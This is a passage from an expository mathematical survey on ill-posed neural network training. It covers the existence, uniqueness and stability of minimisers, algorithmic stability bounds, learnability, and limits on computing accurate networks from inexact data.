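On a finite training set, the ReLU problem is equivalent to a convex problem with finitely many unknowns, since a neuron can be active on only finitely many sets of inputs. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) uses such a convex problem to study how the set of optimal weights changes with the width. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ₂-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) finds a critical width of 0, 1 or 2 for a class of two-layer ReLU networks. At a positive critical width, there are finitely many optimal choices of weights, and below it no network attains the optimum. In the example, the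 critical width is 2, and the optimal weights are unique up to swapping the two neurons. With a third neuron, we can split one neuron into two by multiplying its weights by √s in one copy and √(1 − s) in the other. The function and the penalty stay the same for every s between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many optimal choices of weights.

The function can also remain ambiguous. The functions ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2) and 2 ReLU(x − 1.5) both fit the labels 0, 0, 1 and 3 at the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the penalty leaves out the biases, as it often does in practice, both functions can be written with squared weights that add up to 4, the least possible for an exact fit. But at x = 1.5, the first function predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.

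### Convex problems over measures

We can remove the limit on the number of neurons by describing a network with a measure μ, which assigns positive or negative mass to possible hidden weights. The network computes f(x) = ∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(w, b). An ordinary network puts mass at finitely many points, and the mass at each point is a neuron's outgoing weight. The predictions p are linear in μ, so the objective |p − y|² + 2ν‖μ‖ is convex, where ‖μ‖ is the total absolute mass.

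If the hidden weights come from a compact set and the activation is continuous, a minimiser exists. The measures in a minimising sequence have bounded mass, so they have a subsequence along which the integral of every continuous function converges. The predictions then converge, and the mass of the limit is no larger than the lower limit of the masses. The argument holds for both tanh and ReLU. The difference quotients that approach a derivative have mass 2n, so the penalty on mass excludes them for large n.

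The best predictions p are again unique and change by no more than the labels y do, but the measure μ need not be unique. Let r = y − p, and let φ(w, b) be the prediction vector of a single neuron with hidden weights w and b. At the optimum, |r·φ(w, b)| is at most ν everywhere and equals ν wherever μ has mass. If the vectors φ(w, b) for which equality holds are linearly independent, p determines μ, so μ is unique. This is the case in the two-neuron example, where these vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

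A strictly convex penalty guarantees uniqueness without this condition. For instance, we can fix a probability distribution over the hidden weights, describe μ by its density a relative to this distribution, and penalise the average of a². The objective is then strongly convex in a, which makes the solution unique and stable. However, the problem is now kernel ridge regression, and training no longer selects the hidden weights because the fixed distribution determines the kernel in advance.

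### Adding the missing limits

If a network's image is not closed, we can add the functions that the network approaches but cannot compute. For two tanh neurons that merge, we add the limit of their difference quotient as a new kind of unit. On a finite training set, the enlarged image is closed, so a best model exists without adding a penalty or introducing bias. Dereich and Kassing's generalised responses enlarge the image in this way.

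We gain only the existence of a best model, because ties between best models and jumps in the solution remain whenever some label vector is not realisable. The solution may also have properties that no network of the original architecture has, such as the discontinuity of a step function.

### Networks of continuous depth

In a residual network, each layer adds a correction v(x, θ_t) to its input x. If we let the number of layers grow and the corrections shrink, we get the differential equation x′ = v(x, θ_t), whose weights θ_t are a function of time. The weights now belong to an infinite-dimensional space, where a coercive penalty no longer guarantees a minimiser.

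In *Variational Formulations of ODE-Net as a Mean-Field Optimal Control Problem*, Isobe and Okumura (2024) study this problem with the L² penalty (ε/2)∫|θ_t|²dt and an optional penalty on the average squared speed |v|². They prove that a minimiser exists if v is linear in the weights, with v(x, θ) = θf(x) and f Lipschitz. They also assume that the labels lie in a compact set and that the loss is continuous and grows at most quadratically. They do not expect uniqueness in general, because many choices of θ_t can lead to the same result.

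Linearity matters because the L² penalty does not prevent the weights from oscillating. Suppose that x₁′ = θ and x₂′ = (θ² − 1)² + x₁², both starting at 0, and that the loss is x₂ at time 1. With ε = 0.4, the infimum of the loss plus penalty is 0.19. Switching θ between 0.949 and −0.949 faster and faster approaches this value, because it keeps x₁ close to 0. No θ attains it, because x₁ would have to be exactly 0 throughout, which forces θ = 0 and gives a loss of 1. If v is linear in θ, fast oscillations average out and the infimum is attained.

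Isobe and Okumura compare several other repairs. Penalising the rate at which θ_t changes rules out fast oscillations, but it also restricts the functions the model can approximate, so the loss may stay high. Another approach is to use a penalty large enough to make the objective strongly convex. N. Pogodaev instead allowed θ to be a mixture of values at each moment, which in the example above would be half 0.949 and half −0.949. Isobe and Okumura themselves propose optimising over all vector fields v with a penalty on their squared speed. A minimiser then exists without the linearity assumption, but it need not be a neural network.

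### Accepting near-minimisers

The simplest repair is to accept any network whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the infimum. By the definition of an infimum, such a network exists for every positive ε, whatever the architecture or loss. It is almost never unique, and its weights may be very large.

A tolerance can make the set of acceptable answers stable even if the best answer jumps. In the two-axis example without a penalty, a tolerance of 0.03 on the squared loss makes both (1, 0) and (0, 0.99) acceptable for the labels (1, 0.99), and both remain acceptable for (1, 1.01). Someone who must choose between them still has no reason to prefer either. In ridge regression, by contrast, the acceptable answers are close to each other because they all lie within √(ε/λ) of the solution, which is 0.1 for a tolerance ε = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01.

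Statistical theory often needs no more than a near-minimiser. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, consider n noisy observations of a function g. Their theorem assumes that some network in the class is within ε of g in L² and that the fitted network's mean squared training error is within ε² of the infimum. The expected squared distance from the fitted network to g is then at most a constant times

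ε² + (1 + log N)/n,

where N is the number of functions needed to come within ε² of every function in the class. The constant depends on the noise and on how large the functions can be.

They apply this to functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. The networks have fixed width, a depth proportional to n^(1/6), weights between −1 and 1, and outputs cut off at −1 and 1. The error is then of order n^(−2/3), the best possible rate. They assume an exact minimiser, and an appendix uses the compactness of the set of weights to prove that one exists. But the theorem would also hold with a tolerance of n^(−2/3)/16, or about 0.000006 for a million examples. They bounded the weights mainly to keep N small, which removed a factor of (log n)⁶ from the best earlier rate, and the existence of a minimiser was a by-product.

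*Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the weights by a number T, but requires only a training error within 1/n of the infimum. Its networks use a special activation that is exponential on one side of 0 and a triangular wave on the other. For functions of one variable with bounded slope, these networks also reach the rate n^(−2/3), provided that the squared width times log(eT·width) is proportional to n^(1/3). We can satisfy this condition by keeping T = 1 and widening the network, or by fixing the width and raising T. In the second case, log T grows like n^(1/3), so with a million examples and a proportionality constant of 1, T is about 10⁴³. A bound this large still ensures in theory that a best model exists, but it hardly limits the weights in practice.

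Li and colleagues also study networks that store each weight in a fixed number of bits. There are finitely many of these networks, so at least one has the lowest loss. Li and colleagues break ties by listing the networks in a fixed order and taking the first minimiser. A best network therefore exists and is unique, but it is not stable, because a small label change can still move the minimum to a distant network.

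In these regression results, near-minimisers make similar predictions, though their weights need not be similar. If two fitted networks each have an expected squared distance of at most δ from g, their expected squared distance from each other is at most 4δ. The agreement depends on having enough data for the size of the class and on new inputs following the training distribution.

### The repairs compared

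In the table, stability means that the solution itself varies continuously with the labels, not only the set of solutions.

| Repair | Existence | Uniqueness | Stability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty on a linear or kernel model | yes | yes | yes | bias, and λ must follow the noise |
| Weight decay on a network | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | higher training loss, smaller predictions |
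| Bounded weights | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | solution may depend on the bound |
| Enough neurons to fit all labels | yes | training predictions only | training predictions only | other predictions undetermined |
| Weight decay and at least n ReLU neurons, one hidden layer | yes | training predictions | training predictions | larger network, smaller predictions |
| Penalised measures over hidden weights | yes | training predictions; the measure needs a further condition | training predictions | possibly a very wide network |
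| Adding limit functions, finite training set | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | solution may not be a network of the original kind |
| L² penalty at continuous depth, linear in the weights | yes | not expected | not guaranteed | restricted form of layer |
| Finitely many possible weights, with a fixed order | yes | yes | not guaranteed | rounded weights |
| Near-minimisers | always | no | not for a single choice | a tolerance to choose |

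## Judging the algorithm when the problem is ill-posed

A training run returns one network, even when the training problem has many best networks or none. The algorithm's starting weights, step size and stopping time help determine which one, so the algorithm can be stable when the problem is not. For example, the best predictions of the network c·max(ax, 0) on the inputs 1 and −1 jump when the labels change from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01), as we saw earlier. But under gradient descent with a small step from a = c = 0.5, the predictions converge to (1, 0) for both label vectors. The weight a stays positive, so the network predicts 0 at −1 whatever the second label is. For the second label vector, the resulting loss is slightly above the minimum.

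An algorithm can also be unstable on a well-posed problem. The loss (w − y)² has the single minimiser w = y, but gradient descent with the step size of 1.1 from the earlier example overshoots it by more at every step. After 50 steps from w = 0, changing y by 0.01 changes the output by about 91.

Bounja and colleagues draw the same distinction for convex problems with many minimisers. Knowing whether one chosen solution is stable is not enough to tell whether the set of solutions varies continuously.

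### Uniform and leave-one-out stability

In *Stability and Generalization*, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) defined an algorithm as having uniform stability β if removing one training example never changes its loss on any test example by more than β, whatever the training set. Replacing an example means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

Suppose an algorithm returns the mean, w, of 100 numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing one number changes the sum by at most 1, so it moves the mean by at most 0.01. Removing a number also moves the mean by at most 0.01. If the loss at a new number z is |w − z|, then β is at most 0.01, or at most 1/n for n numbers.

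The median minimises the total absolute error, but it is not uniformly stable. If 51 numbers are 0 and 50 are 1, the median is 0. Changing one 0 to 1 makes the median 1, and the same can happen for any odd number of examples.

Weaker definitions of stability average over random training sets. Leave-one-out stability, for example, can measure the average change in loss at either a new example or the removed one. Averaging matters for the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the majority label of its k closest training examples. Removing a random training example changes the prediction at a given new input with probability at most k/n, or 0.0005 for k = 5 and n = 10,000, so the average change in loss at a new example is small. But some training set has a vote so close that removing one example flips it, so the uniform stability under the 0–1 loss (1 for a wrong class, 0 for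 a right one) is 1.

### From stability to generalisation

An algorithm generalises if its average loss on the training examples (the training error) is close to its average loss over the distribution that produced them (the risk). Bousquet and Elisseeff connected generalisation to stability by swapping a training example for a new one.

Let S be a set of n independent examples, and let S′ be the same set with one example replaced by a new example z′ from the same distribution. Write A(S) for the function the algorithm returns, and assume that the order of the examples does not matter. Since z′ is new to A(S), the average loss of A(S) at z′ is the expected risk. But z′ is a training example for A(S′), so the average loss of A(S′) at z′ is the expected training error. Therefore

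E[risk − training error] = E[loss of A(S) at z′ − loss of A(S′) at z′].

The two training sets differ in one example, so the right-hand side is at most 2β. The argument holds for any number of weights, even if the training problem has no minimiser or more than one.

This controls the average gap. To bound the gap for a single training set, Bousquet and Elisseeff used an inequality of Colin McDiarmid, which limits how far a quantity strays from its mean if no single example affects it much. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most 2β and the training error by at most 2β + M/n. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

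risk ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For the mean of 100 numbers, the terms added to the training error total 0.63 at 95% confidence, although the average gap is at most 0.02. For 10,000 numbers, they total 0.061. The bound approaches the training error as n grows only if β falls faster than 1/√n.

### The rate for ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression is uniformly stable because its objective is strongly convex. Let f minimise the average loss plus λ‖f‖², and let f′ minimise the same objective with the loss at one example z left out. Suppose the loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most σ times the change in the prediction. Suppose the kernel satisfies K(x, x) ≤ κ² for every x, so that no prediction changes by more than κ‖f′ − f‖.

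By strong convexity, each objective is higher at the other's minimiser by at least λ‖f′ − f‖². When we add the two inequalities, everything cancels except the loss at z:

2λ‖f′ − f‖² ≤ (loss of f′ at z − loss of f at z)/n ≤ σκ‖f′ − f‖/n.

Hence ‖f′ − f‖ ≤ σκ/(2λn), and the loss at any example changes by at most σ²κ²/(2λn).

For the squared loss with labels and predictions between 0 and B, we can take σ = 2B, which gives β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn). Predictions outside this range can raise σ by a factor of up to 1 + κ/√λ, but for a fixed λ, β is still of order 1/n.

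The resulting bound on the gap between risk and training error is of order 1/(λ√n), so it is useful only if the penalty shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. With κ = B = 1, λ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.995 for 10,000 examples, which is almost useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. For a million examples it is 0.099. Bousquet and Elisseeff thought a gap of order 1/√(λn) might be achievable, but left the question open.

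### Minimising the training error

Empirical risk minimisation chooses the function in a given class with the lowest training error. It is consistent if the risk of the chosen function tends to the lowest risk in the class as the sample grows. Classical theory explained consistency by the complexity of the class, as *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) recounts. In *Statistical Learning* (2002), Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues instead gave a condition on the algorithm. A short account by Poggio, Rifkin, Mukherjee and Niyogi appeared in *Nature* in 2004, and the journal version of the 2002 work followed in 2006.

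Their condition is that removing one training example changes the loss at that example by an amount that tends to 0 in probability as the sample grows, uniformly over all distributions. For bounded losses, they proved that this is necessary and sufficient for empirical risk minimisation to generalise and to be consistent. For other algorithms, they proved that generalisation follows if the risk and the training error also change little when one example is removed.

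A short calculation shows why the condition suits empirical risk minimisation. Let f be the minimiser for n examples and f′ the minimiser without example z. The loss of f′ at z is at least that of f, because f′ is already at least as good on the other examples and would otherwise beat f on all n. The average change at z is therefore

E[risk of f′] − E[training error of f].

The expected training error of f cannot exceed the lowest risk in the class, because f fits the sample at least as well as any fixed function. The risk of f′ therefore exceeds the lowest risk by at most the average change at z. If this change tends to 0, the method is consistent. Conversely, if the risk and the training error both tend to the lowest risk, the average change tends to 0. If no minimiser exists, near-minimisers can be used instead, provided their tolerance on the average loss shrinks faster than 1/n.

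This kind of stability is much weaker than Hadamard's. It does not require the weights, or even the predictions at most inputs, to settle.

### Problems where minimising the training error fails

Mukherjee and colleagues' result left open whether stability adds anything to the classical theory. A class has uniform convergence if the largest gap between training error and risk across its functions tends to 0 at a rate that holds for every distribution. In supervised classification and regression, this property is equivalent to learnability, meaning that some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk at such a rate. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) pointed out that the proof that stability is necessary had assumed this equivalence, and showed that the equivalence fails for more general learning problems.

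In their example, the algorithm must choose a point h in the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Each training example is an infinite list of random bits, and the loss is the length of h, counting only the coordinates where the bit is 1. The best choice is h = 0, with risk 0. But for any finite sample, there is almost surely a coordinate whose bit is 0 in every example. The unit vector along this coordinate has training error 0 and risk 1/2, so an algorithm that minimises the training error may return it.

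Even a unique minimiser of the training error can have high risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added the small term 0.01·[(h₁ − 1)²/2 + (h₂ − 1)²/4 + …] to the loss, which makes the training error strictly convex with exactly one minimiser. For every sample size, the risk of that minimiser is almost surely at least 1/2, while the risk of h = 0 is 0.01.

The problem is still learnable. Adding (λ/2)‖h‖² to the training objective makes the minimiser stable, because replacing one of the n examples then changes the loss on any example by at most 4L²/(λn), where L bounds the slope of the loss. With λ proportional to 1/√n, the excess risk falls like 1/√n. For a convex loss of slope at most 1 on the unit ball, the excess risk with a million examples is below 0.013 with probability 90%. A fixed bound on ‖h‖ could not replace the penalty, because different distributions need different bounds.

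Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a problem is learnable exactly when some algorithm is stable on average and brings the expected training error arbitrarily close to its infimum as the sample grows. One direction follows from the exchange argument. If ε_stab is the algorithm's average change in loss when one example is replaced, and ε_opt is its expected distance above the lowest training error, then

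E[risk] ≤ E[training error] + ε_stab ≤ lowest risk + ε_opt + ε_stab.

Learning requires both ε_stab and ε_opt to be small. An algorithm that always returns the same function has ε_stab = 0 but usually a large ε_opt. The minimiser in the example has a large ε_stab, even though its ε_opt is 0.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on one randomly chosen example at a time. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) bounded the method's stability by comparing two runs on training sets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and choose examples in the same order.

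Suppose the loss on each example is convex with slope at most L, and its gradient changes by at most H times the change in the weights. If both runs use the same example and the step size is at most 2/H, the step cannot move them further apart. For the loss Hw²/2, for instance, a step of size α multiplies the distance between the runs by |1 − αH|, which is at most 1. With probability 1/n the runs use the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2αL. Adding up these contributions and multiplying by L gives an expected change in loss of at most

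(2L²/n)·(sum of all step sizes).

With a constant step size α and k passes through the data, the bound is 2L²αk. More data does not improve it unless the step size shrinks.

If the loss is strongly convex with constant γ and α is at most 1/H, each shared step multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 − αγ. Differences from earlier steps therefore keep shrinking, and the bound becomes 2L²/(γn), however long training lasts. This result requires the weights to stay in a bounded set, because otherwise the slope of a strongly convex loss has no upper limit.

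Without convexity, a shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1 + αH. With α = 0.01 and H = 1, a thousand such steps could multiply it by about 21,000. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed that the step size at step t is at most c/t. They also used the fact that the runs are identical until they first use the example that differs, which usually takes many steps. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound after T steps grows like T^(q/(q+1))/n, where q = Hc.

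The table shows the bounds for 10,000 examples and L = 1.

| Loss | Step size | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Strongly convex, γ = 0.1 | constant, at most 1/H | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Not convex, H = 1 | 1/t | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Not convex, H = 9 | 1/t | 0.47 | above 1 |

The bounds for non-convex losses are the most relevant to neural networks, but their assumptions are hard to meet. They require step sizes that shrink like 1/t, and over 100,000 steps, steps of 1/t add up to only about 12, compared with 1,000 for a constant step of 0.01. ReLU networks do not have the required smoothness, and the slope of a network's loss is generally unbounded when the weights can grow without limit. Hardt and colleagues showed that the bounds improve with weight decay, which reduces the effective value of H, and with clipping large gradients, which limits L.

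Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one, needs a separate analysis because two runs can keep drifting apart after their gradients agree. If the fraction is 0.9 and the loss is flat, two runs that a single update moves d apart eventually end up d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d apart. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) addresses momentum.

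### Models that fit their data exactly

We cannot use uniform stability to explain why an algorithm that fits every training set exactly might generalise. Suppose the algorithm predicts p at an input x outside the training set. Adding x to the training set with either label must reduce the loss there to zero. Before the addition, the squared loss was p² for label 0 and (1 − p)² for label 1, and at least one of these is 1/4 or more. The uniform stability is therefore at least 1/4, however many examples there are.

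Averaging over training sets does not remove the difficulty if the labels are noisy. When the training error is always zero, the average change in loss at a removed example equals the expected risk of the model trained without it. If the noise has variance 0.04, every model's risk is at least 0.04, so the average change is too. Without noise, the average change can tend to zero, but only if the risk does, so proving stability is as hard as proving that the model predicts well.

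These limits are compatible with the bounds of Hardt and colleagues, which weaken as training continues. We can use the convex bound to estimate how long it takes to fit noise. With noise variance 0.04, L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the step sizes must add up to at least 200 for a run to reach zero training error. At a step size of 0.01, this takes at least 20,000 steps, or two passes through the data.

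### Accurate networks that no algorithm can compute

So far we have assumed that the algorithm can read its training data exactly. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021; journal version 2022), Colbrook, Antun and Hansen dropped this assumption and found problems for which accurate networks exist but no algorithm can find them to a given precision. In their title, "stable" means that a network's output changes little when its input changes slightly, whereas algorithmic stability concerns changes in the training set.

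They studied how to recover an unknown vector x with N entries from m < N measurements y = Ax, as in medical imaging. A common method minimises λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖ over x, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The first term favours vectors with few nonzero entries. The network must map y to a minimiser. Each training problem consists of a matrix A and a finite set S of measurement vectors. The training algorithm is never given their exact entries, which may have infinitely many digits, but for every n it can obtain approximations with error at most 2⁻ⁿ.

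Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, sets out the order of the quantifiers. Choose any whole numbers K ≥ 3 and L ≥ 1. Then there is a class of training problems, with condition numbers of at most 1, for which all of the following hold:

- **K digits.** No algorithm can produce, for every problem in the class, a network with error at most 10⁻ᴷ on even one vector in S. No randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 1/2.
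- **K − 1 digits.** Some algorithm achieves an error of at most 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ on all of S for every problem in the class. But take any such algorithm, any number M and any probability p below 1 − 1/(N + 1 − m). On some problem in the class, with probability above p, the algorithm misses this accuracy or needs more than M pieces of training data.
- **K − 2 digits.** Some algorithm achieves an error of at most 10⁻⁽ᴷ⁻²⁾ on all of S for every problem, using only L pieces of training data.

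Inexact input matters, for example, when minimising |x₁| + |x₂| subject to x₁ + (1 + t)x₂ = 1. For small negative t the solution is (1, 0), and for small positive t it is (0, 1/(1 + t)). At t = 0, every point on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a solution. If an algorithm receives approximations of t that all equal 0, it must stop after reading finitely many of them, and these are also consistent with a tiny positive t and a tiny negative t. A deterministic algorithm gives the same answer in both cases, but the correct solutions are about √2 apart, so its error is at least about 0.7 in one of them. A randomised algorithm that always stops cannot be close to both solutions in the same run, so it cannot be right more than half the time in both cases.

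If we exclude t = 0, an algorithm can keep reading until it has determined the sign of t, but this can take arbitrarily long. The achievable precision also depends on the scale of the problem. If the right-hand side of the constraint is 0.003 instead of 1, the fixed answer (0.0015, 0.0015) always has an error of about 0.002. An error below 0.01 is then easy to achieve, but an error below 0.001 is impossible.

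More computing power does not help, because the algorithm is limited by the information in the data it has read. Colbrook and colleagues proved that the limit of K digits holds even for a machine that can decide whether any ordinary program eventually stops.

In an experiment, they trained two kinds of network on 8,000 samples, with a 19-by-20 matrix built from cosines. One was LISTA, modelled on an iterative method for finding sparse solutions, and the other was their own design, FIRENET. The table shows how far each network's output is from the true minimiser when the input error is at most 2⁻³⁰.

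| Target error | LISTA | FIRENET |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Both networks missed every target but came within a factor of ten of each. For the first two targets, improving the input precision from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ hardly changed the errors. The experiment illustrates the theorem, but the failure of two methods does not prove that every algorithm fails.

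The theorem does not imply that ordinary training must fail. It rules out algorithms that handle every problem in a specially constructed class. For any single problem in that class, some program prints a sufficiently accurate network, although we may not know which program. The theorem also concerns distance to a minimiser, whereas the goal of ordinary training is a low loss. In the small example with t = 0.001, the loss at (1, 0) is only about 0.001 above the minimum, but the point is 1.4 away from the minimiser.

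Extra conditions on the matrix A can rule out such cases. Colbrook and colleagues assumed that vectors A sends close to zero cannot be concentrated on a few entries. If x is nearly sparse, any vector with a low objective value is then close to x, up to an error that depends on the noise and on how far x is from being sparse. Under this assumption, their algorithm constructs FIRENETs whose remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. These networks are also stable to changes in the measurements.

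*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) gives a related result for classification. For many simple problems, training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable to small changes in its input, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. This happens because the architecture is fixed in advance, so it could happen even with exact training data.
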